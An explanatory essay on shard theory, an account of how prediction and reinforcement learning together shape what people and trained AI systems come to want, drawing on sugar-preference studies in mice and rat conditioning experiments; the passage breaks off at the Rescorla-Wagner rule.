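# Shard theory: how prediction and reward together determine what people come to want

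## Prediction, reward and the question of what we come to want

Shard theory is an account of how people come to want things. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, set it out in a series of online essays in 2022. They propose that the genome supplies a few crude reward signals and some general ways of learning, and that most of what a person wants develops from these during life. Pope and Turner work on artificial intelligence and hoped to learn how a trained system acquires goals, but the theory is mainly about people.

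Shard theory starts from a mismatch between what the brain treats as rewarding from birth and what people come to want. Inborn reward signals seem to respond to simple conditions, such as sugar on the tongue or perhaps the sight of a smile. People want far more particular things, such as a certain friend's company on Friday, a tidy house or a brother's recovery. No inborn detector responds to a tidy house, and it's hard to see how one could. Yet people will give up sweet things to have a tidy house or help a brother recover, so these wants aren't just an indirect way of getting sugar.

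### Two ways of learning

In self-supervised learning, the brain predicts what input will come next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself to predict better. This process doesn't involve reward. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) gives the example of guessing what lies at the edge of your vision before you look at it, and sometimes being surprised. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope added that the brain predicts its own body as well as the world, and does so over several timescales at once, from what the eyes will see in the next second to whether an illness is coming.

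The knowledge that builds up in this way is the world model. A person who hasn't opened the fridge today still expects to find milk in it, because their world model includes what is inside the closed fridge. A concept is a reusable piece of the world model. For example, the same representation of "my friend" becomes active when a person hears her voice on the phone, sees her coat on a hook or thinks of Friday evening.

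A reward circuit is inborn and sends a signal when some simple condition holds. Pope and Turner's standard example is a hypothetical circuit that takes input from the taste buds and from the body's need for food, and fires when a hungry person has sugar on the tongue. The signal reinforces the thoughts and actions that came just before it, making them more likely in similar situations. In Udell's example, a baby happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue, and from then on he is more likely to reach out when he sees a bright red disc in the middle of his view.

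Much is happening in a brain when a reward arrives, and credit assignment is the process that determines which parts of that activity the reward strengthens. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the theory, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers the reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

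Pope and Turner deliberately leave open what rule the brain uses to determine which computations a reward strengthens. Udell offers a candidate, which he admits is sloppy. A reward strengthens every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds, except those already running just before then. This rule would also strengthen a stray twitch of the foot, but Udell argues that the twitch won't reliably come before later rewards, so its gains won't add up, whereas anything that helps bring about the reward will keep gaining. The learner should then end up attached to many different things that tend to accompany the reward.

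The two ways of learning depend on each other. Udell argues that reward comes too rarely to train a randomly wired network in a complicated world, so most of the learning has to come from prediction. Credit assignment also can only strengthen thoughts that occurred. A baby without any concept of a friend can't have thought about one, so no reward, however well timed, could make him value friends as such.

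### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner rest all this on three assumptions, which they regard as fairly mainstream.

Shard theory's first assumption is that the cortex starts life with locally random wiring. The genome sets the brain's overall plan, including which regions connect to which, but the fine connections within a region begin more or less at random and acquire their content through learning. The assumption comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, who extends it to the cerebellum and the whole telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain that includes the cortex.

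Turner mentions two findings that suggest what a patch of cortex does depends on the input it receives. When experimenters rerouted the fibres from ferrets' eyes into the region that normally handles sound, something like a visual cortex seemed to grow there. And learning a new language seems to produce a new language area close to the old one. People also value things that didn't exist while the brain was evolving, like photographs of their own past. A gene specifically for valuing photographs is unlikely, but this is weaker evidence than the ferret finding, because an inborn attachment to family could explain why people love the photographs.

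One objection to this assumption is that vision and language settle in roughly the same parts of the brain in nearly everybody, which looks like inborn design. Turner guesses that this happens because the brain learns to move information efficiently. The optic nerve enters at a fixed point and the most efficient place to process images is near it, so everyone's learning arrives at a similar map. On AXRP, Pope softened the assumption further. He said that the genome does structure the various cortices, but that this structure carries little information about behaviour. He added that the genome wires some circuits exactly, like the one that keeps the heart beating and probably the one that pulls a hand back from pain. He also rejected the idea of a blank slate. For any behavioural trait, he starts by guessing that genes and environment matter about equally, and that the genes act mostly through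 the reward circuits. For example, a person whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will tend to grow up liking ice cream.

This is the most disputed of the three assumptions, and much depends on it, including the inference that genes can't refer directly to a learned concept. Turner has said that if it turned out to be false, he would have less confidence in the whole mechanism and would start looking for other ways evolution shapes what people want.

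The next assumption, that the brain learns by prediction, is better supported. Pope and Turner mean prediction at every level, from whether a single cell in the visual cortex will detect an edge to whether you are about to recognise your friend Bill. They draw on predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience that treat prediction as the brain's main function, and on the book *On Intelligence*, which argues for this view at length. Pope also points out that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, with a comparatively small amount of reward training to direct them, and he thinks the brain combines prediction and reward in much the same way. The comparison shows that prediction can build rich knowledge, but only evidence about brains can establish whether the brain builds its knowledge this way.

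Finally, they assume that the brain learns by reinforcement, driven by inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain. Few people would deny that animals repeat what brought them reward. Physiological evidence also supports the assumption, since the dopamine system appears to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, which is the quantity that a standard class of reinforcement learning algorithms learns from. But animals also come to find new things rewarding. If a trainer makes a sound before each treat, Pope told AXRP, the sound itself becomes rewarding to the dog. Pope and Turner's main essay sets such learned rewards aside, which is a real gap because most of an adult's rewards may be learned.

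Pope said that prediction and reinforcement cover most, but not all, of what matters in human learning. He said that infants probably look at face-like shapes more than at other things, which changes what they learn about but is neither a reward nor a prediction. He added that the distances between brain regions and the noise in neurons may also affect what people learn.

### What a shard is

Pope and Turner use "value" to mean any context-dependent influence on decisions, which is much broader than the everyday meaning. An urge to eat doughnuts counts as a value, and so does a fear of spiders that a person would gladly lose. An influence counts whether or not the person approves of it, and on this account approval consists of other influences weighing in favour of keeping it.

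"Context" also has a special sense here, meaning the inputs that reach a circuit in the brain at a given moment, including thoughts as well as sights and sounds. Someone who avoids the sweets aisle in a supermarket is managing her own context, because she knows that the pull of sweets will be much stronger once she can see them. An agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes would have no reason to avoid the aisle.

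A shard is a set of these influences that grew from similar past rewards. After a child has had many good times with a friend, the habits, thoughts and plans that those times strengthened make up a friendship shard. The shard should act most strongly in situations like the ones that formed it. Turner reports that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them.

In shard theory, a shard "bids" for a plan when it becomes active in a way that has made plans of that sort more likely in the past. The word can suggest little people in the head, each with its own aims, but the theory's proponents guess that most shards optimise for something only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does. On this view, shards don't have their own world models, and many are hardly more than reflexes. A shard also doesn't need a single aim. One part of a family shard might favour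 plans in which the whole family is happy, while another part favours whatever would make your mother proud.

Turner suggests that shards share one world model, though he calls this a guess. Udell agrees that small shards are just triggered sequences of behaviour, but he treats large ones as agents that negotiate and can plan against each other, and he allows that some may have their own world models. Ordinary memory gives this last idea some support. People who are upset recall sad things more easily than people who are happy, so different moods may activate different knowledge as well as different desires.

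Nobody has a procedure for finding shards in a brain or a neural network, and there is no agreed test for where one shard stops and the next begins. Until such a test exists, "shard" works better as a name for what reinforcement produces than as a hypothesis about it, and the testable content has to come from the theory's other claims.

### Where the theory came from

*Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner and colleagues, is a series of essays that began appearing on the forum LessWrong in July 2022. Its motive is reflected in the title of an early essay, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Shard Theory* argues that researchers should study how humans come to care about friends, justice or anything else in the world around them, because humans are the only general intelligences known to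 have done so.

Pope made the case on AXRP with a comparison. Suppose you want to reproduce a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph will match the colours better than a second painter could, but the painter's copy will also have brushstrokes and the smell of paint, which a photograph lacks. Repeating the process that made something can preserve features you didn't know to ask for. The comparison assumes that AI training and human learning are similar enough for one to repeat the other, and Pope is more confident of that than many of his colleagues are.

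The theory draws heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain, as Turner acknowledges. One reviewer of the main essay complained that almost none of its true claims were original, since most were already familiar from predictive processing and from models of the mind as many interacting agents. In this reviewer's view, the new claims were mostly confused, and the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. The complaint about originality has some merit, as CHAI also describes the theory as starting from predictive processing and reinforcement learning. But whether the theory combines these parts correctly is a separate question, and its most interesting claim is about how they fit together.

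### The ordering conjecture

Pope and Turner conjecture that "the order in which the brain learns abstractions" makes it "convergent to care ...". "Abstraction" is their word for a concept, and "convergent" means that many different learning histories lead to the same result.

Prediction gives the child in the earlier example a concept of her friend early, because the friend is a large and regular part of what she has to predict. She then uses the concept in decisions, such as going to the friend's house or showing her the beetle. When the friend smiles and a reward follows, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts about the friend that led to the decision. It doesn't strengthen the thought "this will set off my reward circuit", because the child has no such concept and the thought played no part in the decision. She may read about reward circuits years later, but by then the friend already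 matters to her, and a plan to stimulate the circuit directly would have to compete with everything she already cares about. "The shard theory of human values" works through the same steps in detail for a baby and a pouch of juice.

On a weak reading, the conjecture is that nobody can want something they have no concept of, which is close to a truism. The stronger reading is that the order in which people learn concepts determines which of the several things that accompany a reward they come to want. A friend's smile, for example, accompanies the friend, faces in general, approval and a pleasant feeling. If a child has all four concepts by the time the rewards arrive, order alone can't explain why she comes to want the friend. Something about credit assignment has to explain it, and the theory leaves that part open.

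The main essay acknowledges that this account is speculative. A footnote to its timeline of how a baby's world model might develop says that the timeline is made up and that many details are probably wrong. This matters because the claim is about the order in which concepts develop. The mechanism may be plausible, but the essay doesn't measure which concepts come first or what happens when the order changes.

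It also helps to keep the conjecture apart from other claims that go under the same name. Turner himself has said that calling the whole thing a "theory" may have been a mistake, and someone could accept the conjecture while rejecting most of the following:

- Trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. The conjecture gives one reason to expect this, but there could be others, and it could hold even if order had nothing to do with it.
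- Shards that plan ahead gain control over those that don't. A concern for health steers a person away from the sweet shop, the craving goes without its usual reinforcement, and it fades. This is about what happens to desires once they exist.
- Shards may eventually bargain their way to something like a single consistent set of goals. This is more speculative still, and mostly concerns very capable future AI.
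- A designer could choose a schedule of rewards that reliably gives an AI the values she wants. That takes much more than the conjecture does, since she would have to predict the process well enough to run it backwards, from the values to the training.
- What an agent ends up valuable to itself depends heavily on its early experience and rather little on the design of its network.

The last of these seems to conflict with the conjecture. If early accidents have a large effect on what someone ends up wanting, it isn't clear why people should converge on anything. The two can be reconciled if nearly everyone learns the same basic concepts through prediction, in nearly the same order, because they live in similar worlds. People would then reliably come to care about friends, food and houses, but accidents of reward would determine which ones. This is reasonable, but it requires the order of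 learning to be stable across people whose experiences differ a good deal, which Pope and Turner assume without demonstrating.

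## Juice: how one desire forms

Pope and Turner use the example of a baby who comes to want apple juice to explain how a desire forms. They call the story highly specific speculation and say they leave out the hedges only to keep it short. In the story, the genome contributes the sugar circuit described earlier.

At first the baby has hardly any world model. She picks up a juice pouch by chance, sips, and the reward circuit fires. The reward strengthens the computations that moved her hand, and after enough repetitions she has a reflex that moves her arm towards any juice pouch in the middle of her view. A room with juice behind her looks the same to her as a room without any, so she can't learn to act differently in them, however often she gets a reward. She also can't learn a plan with several steps.

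### How prediction changes what she can learn

Meanwhile, the baby predicts her own experience all day, whether or not she gets juice. In Pope and Turner's invented timeline, cells in the first visual area of the cortex come to detect edges. The baby then learns a simple model of herself, and later learns that objects go on existing when she can't see them (object permanence).

Prediction would favour something like this order. An edge usually continues in the same direction, so detecting one piece of it helps to predict what the neighbouring cells will receive, and this takes no knowledge of objects. The baby's own arms are the next easiest thing to predict, because they are always there and the best clue to where a hand will be is the command she has just sent to her muscles. Object permanence is harder to learn, because the baby needs some representation of the pouch and some way to tell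 its movements from her own. It still improves prediction, since a pouch that goes behind a cushion usually comes out again, and a brain that forgot it would be wrong each time.

The order may not come entirely from learning, though. In one study, chicks that had never met another animal behaved as though hidden objects still existed. If human babies have a similar expectation from birth, then genes set part of the order that Pope and Turner attribute to prediction. The juice story would still hold, since the baby only has to represent unseen juice before the next reward arrives. The wider claim that genes can't specify what is in the world model would be harder to defend.

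Now suppose the baby's world model includes a juice pouch behind her. By chance she turns round and sees the pouch, and her existing reflex makes her grab it and drink. The turn came shortly before the reward, so the reward strengthens turning as well as grabbing. It strengthens turning in the context she was in, which included an active representation of juice behind her. After many repetitions, she turns round only when she believes there is juice there. Her senses can't distinguish a room with juice behind her from one without, which is why shard theory counts thoughts as part of the context.

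Planning begins in much the same way. The baby has already learned what her movements lead to, because she needed this to predict her own experience. A crude plan needs one more link, from that prediction to action. Pope and Turner's example is a rule that issues "motor command 5214" (a label for one of her many possible movements) if it will probably bring a juice pouch into view. When a sip follows, the reward strengthens that link. So prediction supplies most of what planning requires, and reward only has to connect it to action.

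By now other rewards have built other shards, and these can conflict. The baby might turn towards the juice, then back towards a friendly adult, then towards the juice again, and end up with neither. Dithering brings no reward, so she should learn to settle on one plan at a time. Pope and Turner describe this settling as bidding. The juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, other shards bid for theirs, and what the baby does reflects their combined influence. The bids depend on her world model, so if she believes the pouch is empty, the juice shard doesn't bid for turning round.

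Something like bidding seems to happen in the lamprey, an eel-like fish with a fairly simple brain. Separate regions of its forebrain each handle one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing a predator, and send signals of varying strength to the striatum, part of a group of brain structures called the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia block every behaviour by default and release only the one with the strongest signal. This makes bidding more biologically plausible, but the lamprey's signals compete over what its muscles do now, whereas shards have to compete over imagined futures. One critic complained that shard theorists start with reflexes, end with something like negotiating agents, and say too little about what happens in between. To fill that gap in the juice example, Pope and Turner offer little more than a link from a predicted outcome to a movement.

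### Why she wants the juice and not the reward signal

Pope and Turner think the baby comes to want juice rather than the sugar circuit's signal, even though the signal comes with every sip. As with the child and her friend, the reward could strengthen only the thought that guided the baby's hand, which was of juice and not of the sugar circuit. They also think this is one reason most adults don't want to wirehead, which means triggering their own reward signals directly.

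A small calculation shows the logic. It is only an illustration, far simpler than anything in a baby's brain. Suppose the chance that the baby grabs is

p = sigmoid(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The feature f₁ is 1 when her representation of juice is active and 0 when it isn't, and f₂ works the same way for a representation of the reward signal. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each feature pushes her towards grabbing. When she grabs and gets a reward, each weight changes by

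Δwᵢ = (learning rate) × (reward) × (1 − p) × fᵢ

This is a simple case of REINFORCE, a learning rule that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them (discussed in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein, 2025). The factor 1 − p shrinks the changes as grabbing becomes more certain.

With the learning rate and the reward both set to 1 and both weights starting at 0, the baby's chance of grabbing is initially 0.5. If only the juice feature is active, the first rewarded grab raises its weight from 0 to 0.5. Her chance of grabbing is now about 0.62, so the second rewarded grab adds about 0.38 and brings the weight to about 0.88. The reward-signal feature is 0 throughout, so its weight stays at 0.

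| Rewarded grabs | Juice weight (only juice active) | Reward-signal weight (only juice active) | Each weight (both active) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.95 |

If both features are active, their weights rise together, and the baby becomes exactly as attracted to the thought of the reward signal as to the thought of juice. So the argument depends on the assumption that the reward-signal feature is inactive, which the calculation can't prove.

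This assumption is reasonable for the reward signal itself, since a baby knows nothing about her own brainstem. It's much less obvious for sweetness. The baby has tasted sweet things many times, so prediction should give her a concept of sweetness early, and she may well expect the taste as the pouch comes near. Both features are then active, and she should come to want the taste about as much as the juice. That may be true of babies. But it means that strengthening whatever was active doesn't favour an object in the world over the experience of it, so Pope and Turner need something more to explain why people care about the object.

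In this calculation, the order matters when one feature becomes active later than the other. After ten rewarded grabs with only the juice feature active, the juice weight is about 2.26 and the baby grabs about nine times in ten. If the reward-signal feature then becomes active too, the eleventh grab adds only about 0.09 to each weight. The two weights keep growing by equal amounts, so the juice weight stays larger as long as the features are always active together. This is a small example of the ordering conjecture, and experiments on competition between cues would have to test whether real animals learn this way.

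### Sugar on the tongue and sugar in the gut

The sugar circuit in the story is hypothetical, but physiologists have studied in some detail how mice come to prefer sugar. Sweetness on the tongue is only one of the signals involved, and probably not the one that makes mice choose sugar over other sweet things.

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice that can't taste sweetness because they lack TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need in order to pass the signal on. These mice still developed a strong preference for sugar solutions. Drinking sugar also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, as tasty food normally does.

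The training procedure shows that the preference attached to a side of the cage. In *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues, 2012), the experimenters first found out which side each mouse liked to drink from, then put water on that side and sugar on the other. For six days, each mouse had one spout for half an hour a day, alternating between sugar and water. When the mice had both spouts again, they drank a larger share from the sugar side than they had before training. The earlier experiments had found no such effect with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Of seven mice with electrodes in their brains, only five ended up preferring the sugar side.

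These mice couldn't taste the sugar, so they had to rely on another cue, and the experimenters had made location a reliable one. This fits the juice story well, because the reward came from inside the body and the preference attached to a feature of the world that was already there. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that, 70 to 79 per cent of the time, sweet-blind mice chose the side where sugar had been. Sweet-blind mice without a particular group of neurons in the hypothalamus chose it 50 per cent of the time, which is chance.

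Oliveira-Maia and colleagues also found that damage to part of the insular cortex, which contains the main taste area, abolished the learned preference, although the mice could still detect sugar. So the cortex is involved in the preference even when it has no taste to process. Pope and Turner would expect this, since they locate most learned concepts in the cortex.

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, traced a route from the gut to the brain. They let ordinary mice choose between glucose and an artificial sweetener, acesulfame K, at equally attractive concentrations. At first the mice drank from both bottles at about the same rate. Within a day they had shifted strongly towards glucose, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing else. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

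The route runs through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. Glucose in the intestine excites about 4 to 5 per cent of the nerve's sensory cells that Tan and colleagues examined, and these excite cells in a brainstem region called the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract. When the experimenters silenced those brainstem cells, the mice still chose sweet drinks over water, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. Liking sweetness and learning to prefer sugar therefore depend on partly separate circuits, whereas the juice story includes only one circuit.

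The final experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closest to testing this account directly. They engineered mice so that a drug would switch on these brainstem cells, then added the drug to whichever flavour, cherry or grape, the mice liked less because it was less sweet. Preference for that flavour rose from 18 to 61 per cent, compared with a change from 19 to 21 per cent in mice without the engineered receptor. So an artificial signal can make an arbitrary flavour attractive, much as the sugar circuit is supposed to do for juice. But the drug was still in the bottle during the final test, so the mice may have been drinking for the drug's effect. Offering the flavour without the drug would show whether they had come to want the flavour itself.

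The gut signal is hard to fit into this account because it comes late. Juice reaches the tongue at once, but it has to pass through the stomach before the intestine can detect it. The nerve itself is quick enough. Tan and colleagues saw reliable responses to ten-second pulses of glucose, and *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) found that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex immediately. However, both groups delivered the glucose straight to the intestine, so their timings don't include the time juice takes to get there from the mouth.

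Some of the reward may come later still. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* compares glucose with MDG, a close relative that the gut's glucose transporter recognises but the body can't use for energy. Mice much preferred flavours paired with glucose in the stomach to those paired with MDG. Glucose in the vein from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine, but MDG didn't. But Tan and colleagues found that mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener, just as they did glucose, and concluded that calories don't matter. The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. There may be one signal from the gut and another after the sugar is absorbed. The vagus may not be the only route. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer glucose-paired flavours after surgeons had cut the nerve below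 the diaphragm.

By the time the baby's gut detects the juice, she may have dropped the pouch and started watching the dog. A rule that strengthened only what was active just before the reward would then make her fonder of the dog. Udell's thirty-second window has the same problem, because she may have reached for the pouch more than thirty seconds earlier. Learning is easier for the mice because they are still drinking when the signal arrives, and the flavour or place is still there. Repetition should help the baby too, because the dog won't be there every time.

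Taste could also bridge the gap. Sweetness on the tongue usually comes before glucose in the gut, so it could become a learned reward that strengthens reaching right away. This may well happen in ordinary mice and babies, who also seem to like sweetness from the start. But a learned reward of this kind involves a prediction that something good is coming, and the rule in the calculation doesn't include one.

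It isn't certain that babies learn to like juice in this way. Charles Zuker, who heads the laboratory where Tan worked, believes people have essentially the same glucose-sensing pathway, according to HHMI, which funds the laboratory. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that findings in rodents don't establish what determines children's choices. Also, most of the sugar in apple juice is fructose, which hardly activates the circuit that Tan and colleagues found, so the baby would have to rely on the glucose in the juice.

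### Whether the story needs shards

The sugar experiments fit the juice story, but they also fit most other theories of how animals learn from reward. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has asked what shard theory adds to these. He compares it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best Go players. In his simplified version of AlphaGo, an encoder turns raw input into a useful representation, a decoder uses that representation to choose actions, and a further network, the value head, uses it to estimate how well things are going. Something close to self-supervised learning trains the encoder and decoder, and occasional hard-coded rewards train the value head. To Roger, shard theory looks like the same arrangement with a collection of shards in place of the value head.

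A value head is a neural network, and neural networks often respond differently in different contexts. So Roger's arrangement would also produce a baby who wants juice more when she sees it, and whose desire depends on her concept of juice. He asks whether "shard" is just a convenient description of what such a network learns, or a claim that it is a particular kind of network, since some networks wouldn't be very shard-like. He considers one possible difference, that the parts of a value network might not easily reflect on each other, but he thinks it is a weak one because people don't do much of that either.

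I think he is right about the juice story as far as the basic attachment goes.

The calculation above uses two features and a learning rule, but no shards. Turner has said that the best way to falsify shard theory is through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement. But Roger's arrangement also assumes that the brain learns by reinforcement, so testing that assumption can't distinguish between the two accounts.

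The best reply is that a shard isn't supposed to estimate anything, whereas AlphaGo's value network predicts who will win and training corrects it when it is wrong. When a reader described shards as predictions of reward, Turner answered that past rewards shaped them and that they now usually push towards cake or juice without forecasting the reward. The reader then gave the example of someone who has a mouth operation and knows that they won't like cake any more. Their cake shard would still push them towards a slice when they saw one, and it would fade only after enough disappointing bites. A system that chose by estimated reward could adjust before the first bite, if its estimates drew on what it knew about the operation.

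This difference is real but modest, since a value head that learned only from experience would also take several bites to catch up. Shards might also differ from a value head if desires come in pieces that can weaken one at a time, a property a single value network need not have. But the juice story gives no reason to expect such separation, because it follows one desire and barely explains how that desire stays separate from the rest.

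### Reinforcing actions or predicting reward

Turner's answer depends on how the brain uses reward, which he and Pope leave open. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are either policy-gradient or value-based. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the tendency to act, as in the calculation with the two features. Value-based methods learn to predict each action's long-run reward and choose actions by comparing the predictions. In 2021 Bennett, Niv and Langdon proposed policy-gradient learning as a minimal, "value-free" model of how animals learn from the results of their actions. If the brain works this way, the juice story needs little change. The baby's tendency to reach depends directly on her concept of juice, and nothing in her brain has to represent expected reward when she reaches out.

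Fox and Loewenstein argue that "value-free" is the wrong name for policy-gradient methods, which can act without values but need them to learn. Each update has to reflect how successful an action was, which depends on all the reward that followed and not just the immediate reward. The two are the same when there is only one choice and one reward, as in the grabbing example, but they differ when the baby turns round. Turning brings no sugar by itself, so a rule that counted only immediate reward would never strengthen it.

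REINFORCE deals with this by adding up the rewards that arrive after the turn, so the learner must keep a record of the episode until the outcome is known. A value-based learner doesn't need the record because it updates its predictions at every step. Once the sight of a pouch predicts sugar, turning round to see one immediately raises the reward the baby expects, and she can learn from that increase. This helps considerably when some of the reward comes from the gut minutes later. But some policy-gradient methods keep a running trace of recent actions, so the delay doesn't rule out direct reinforcement.

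Much of the juice story still holds if the brain learns to predict reward. Suppose the baby's predicted reward is V = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂, with the same two features, and each vᵢ changes after each sip by (learning rate) × (reward − V) × fᵢ. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 and only the juice feature active, v₁ rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first sip and to 0.75 after the second, while v₂ stays at 0. The prediction is a number that rises when the baby thinks of juice, and the baby can have it without any concept of reward.

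The two rules differ more in what happens when the reward stops. Suppose the pouches turn out to contain water. Under the direct rule, the reward is now 0, so the weights don't change and the baby keeps grabbing as often as before. Under the prediction rule, the first sip of water produces an error of −0.75 and cuts v₁ in half, to 0.375. Real animals do give up on rewards that stop coming. The usual fix for the direct rule is to subtract the expected reward from the actual one, so that a disappointment makes the action less likely. But this requires the learner to predict reward. The fading of Turner's cake shard also seems to require such a prediction.

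The dopamine signals mentioned earlier suggest that the brain keeps such predictions, but it is less clear whether it also uses them to choose. According to Fox and Loewenstein, the evidence that the brain represents the values of actions is weaker than researchers once thought. They add that the two families generally arrive at the same best behaviour, and that in some cases even the course of learning in one maps onto the other, so it may be hard to tell them apart by watching what an animal does.

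The difference matters most once the baby can plan. If she favours plans because they contain juice, she has no reason to choose one that would produce the reward without the juice. If she instead favours plans by predicted reward, she will choose juice only while nothing else that has set off the signal brings more reward.

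## Which cue gets the credit in animal learning

Turner describes logging in to find that his friend John has complimented one of his essays. By default he might think "this feels good because John complimented me", and the reward would then make him more likely to seek approval from John and others. He would rather strengthen the thinking that led to the compliment, so he deliberately turns his attention to that. He had thought carefully that spring, and when Pope made a claim about wireheading that confused him, he had stopped to ask whether it was true. Turner admits that he has no tight argument that this redirects credit assignment and that he does it on a hunch.

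Many things came before the good feeling, including John, praise in general, the website and months of work, and thoughts about any of them might get the credit. Animal experiments help show which cues get the credit because the experimenter chooses which cues come before a reward and which the animal meets first.

### Cues learned before any reward

Sensory preconditioning, a procedure dating to Brogden (1939), comes close to the conditions of the ordering conjecture, because the animal learns about a cue through prediction alone and the reward arrives later. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) played two pairs of sounds to 22 hungry rats. Cue A always came just before cue B, and cue C just before cue D. The rats heard each pair 12 times, without food. Over the next four days, two sugar pellets followed B 48 times, while nothing followed D. When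 the experimenters later played A and C alone, the rats spent more time at the food cup during A than during C, although A had never come before food.

The rats had learned that A leads to B when neither sound mattered, and they used this knowledge once B became important. Both steps seem to need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. In *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012) found that inactivating this region during the final test removed the extra response to A but left the response to B intact. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) inactivated it only while 21 rats heard the original pairs, and these rats later responded similarly to A and C. The 22 control rats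 responded more to A, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, people made the same sort of inference, predicting rewards from cues that had never been paired with one.

Sharpe and colleagues found that the rats wanted B but not A, even though they had learned that A signalled food. They gave the rats two levers, one of which played A for two seconds and the other C. The rats pressed both only a little and showed no preference, although in a second session they pressed readily for B.

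Sharpe and colleagues then gave 15 other rats the same training in the opposite order, with B and food first and the A–B pairs afterwards. These rats did work for A, about as much as for B. The two orders were tested in separate experiments, which makes the comparison less direct, but the training was otherwise identical.

The order of learning mattered, which goes against the simplest reading of the conjecture. Rats that knew about A before any reward arrived didn't come to want it, but rats that learned about A later did, because by then A led to something they already valued. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that a cue has to be paired with something the animal values at the time. If so, knowing about something early isn't enough to make an animal want it.

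Rats' visits to the food cup also bear on Turner's cake shard, which fades only after disappointing bites. After their main test, Hart and colleagues let 13 of the control rats eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, either straight after eating or a day later. The rats injected straight away later ate fewer pellets. They also went to the cup less when they first heard A again, before A had led them to a pellet they now disliked. Lever-pressing for a cue like B is different. According to Sharpe and colleagues, rats keep working for a cue that used to come before food even after the food has lost its appeal. That attraction behaves much like a shard, while visits to the cup depend on what food the rat currently expects and how much it wants that food.

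Dopamine responds to cues like A as well as to cues like B. Sharpe and colleagues argue that if A has no value, this response can't be an error in predicting value, and that it may reflect surprise about what the animal senses. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) uses the same kind of task and makes the broader claim in its title. Shard theory treats prediction and reinforcement as separate ways of learning. They may still be separate, but if they share a teaching signal, it would be harder to tell which one a given burst of dopamine serves.

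### When familiarity slows learning

Latent inhibition seems to show the reverse of sensory preconditioning. An animal that has heard a tone many times with nothing following it is slower to learn that the tone now comes before food or a shock than an animal that has never heard the tone.

A simple average shows how this could happen. Suppose an animal estimates the chance of food after a tone as the fraction of tones so far that were followed by food. If the first five tones it hears are all followed by food, its estimate is 1. If it has already heard twenty tones without food, the same five pairings raise its estimate only to 5/25, or 0.2. Gershman (2017) proposes a more complex model, in which an animal's beliefs about how cues relate to outcomes affect how much it learns from a surprise. The model covers both latent inhibition and the dopamine response in sensory preconditioning.

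The two effects have opposite implications for a theory that stresses what was learned first. In both, the animal gets to know a cue before any reward. This early exposure lets cue A guide behaviour as soon as the reward arrives, but it delays learning about the tone. The difference seems to arise because the animal learned that A came before B, which made A informative once B mattered, but learned that nothing followed the tone.

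Latent inhibition partly helps the ordering conjecture. A baby sees her bedroom curtains every day, presumably has a concept of them early, and often drinks juice in front of them. If early concepts got the credit just for being early, she should grow fond of the curtains. Latent inhibition gives a reason why she doesn't. But it also implies that a friend who has often been in the room when nothing good happened should be harder to get attached to than a stranger who arrives with the first treat.

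### A rule for dividing the credit

Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking, published in 1969, are the best-known evidence that an earlier cue can keep a later one from gaining credit. He repeatedly played a noise to one group of rats and then shocked their feet. Next, he gave this group and a control group the noise and a light together, followed by the shock. When he presented the light alone, the control rats were strongly afraid of it, but the rats that had already learned about the noise showed little fear, even though both groups had seen the light before a shock equally often. Kamin concluded that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and the noise had already taught the first group to expect the shock.

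Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule in 1972. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

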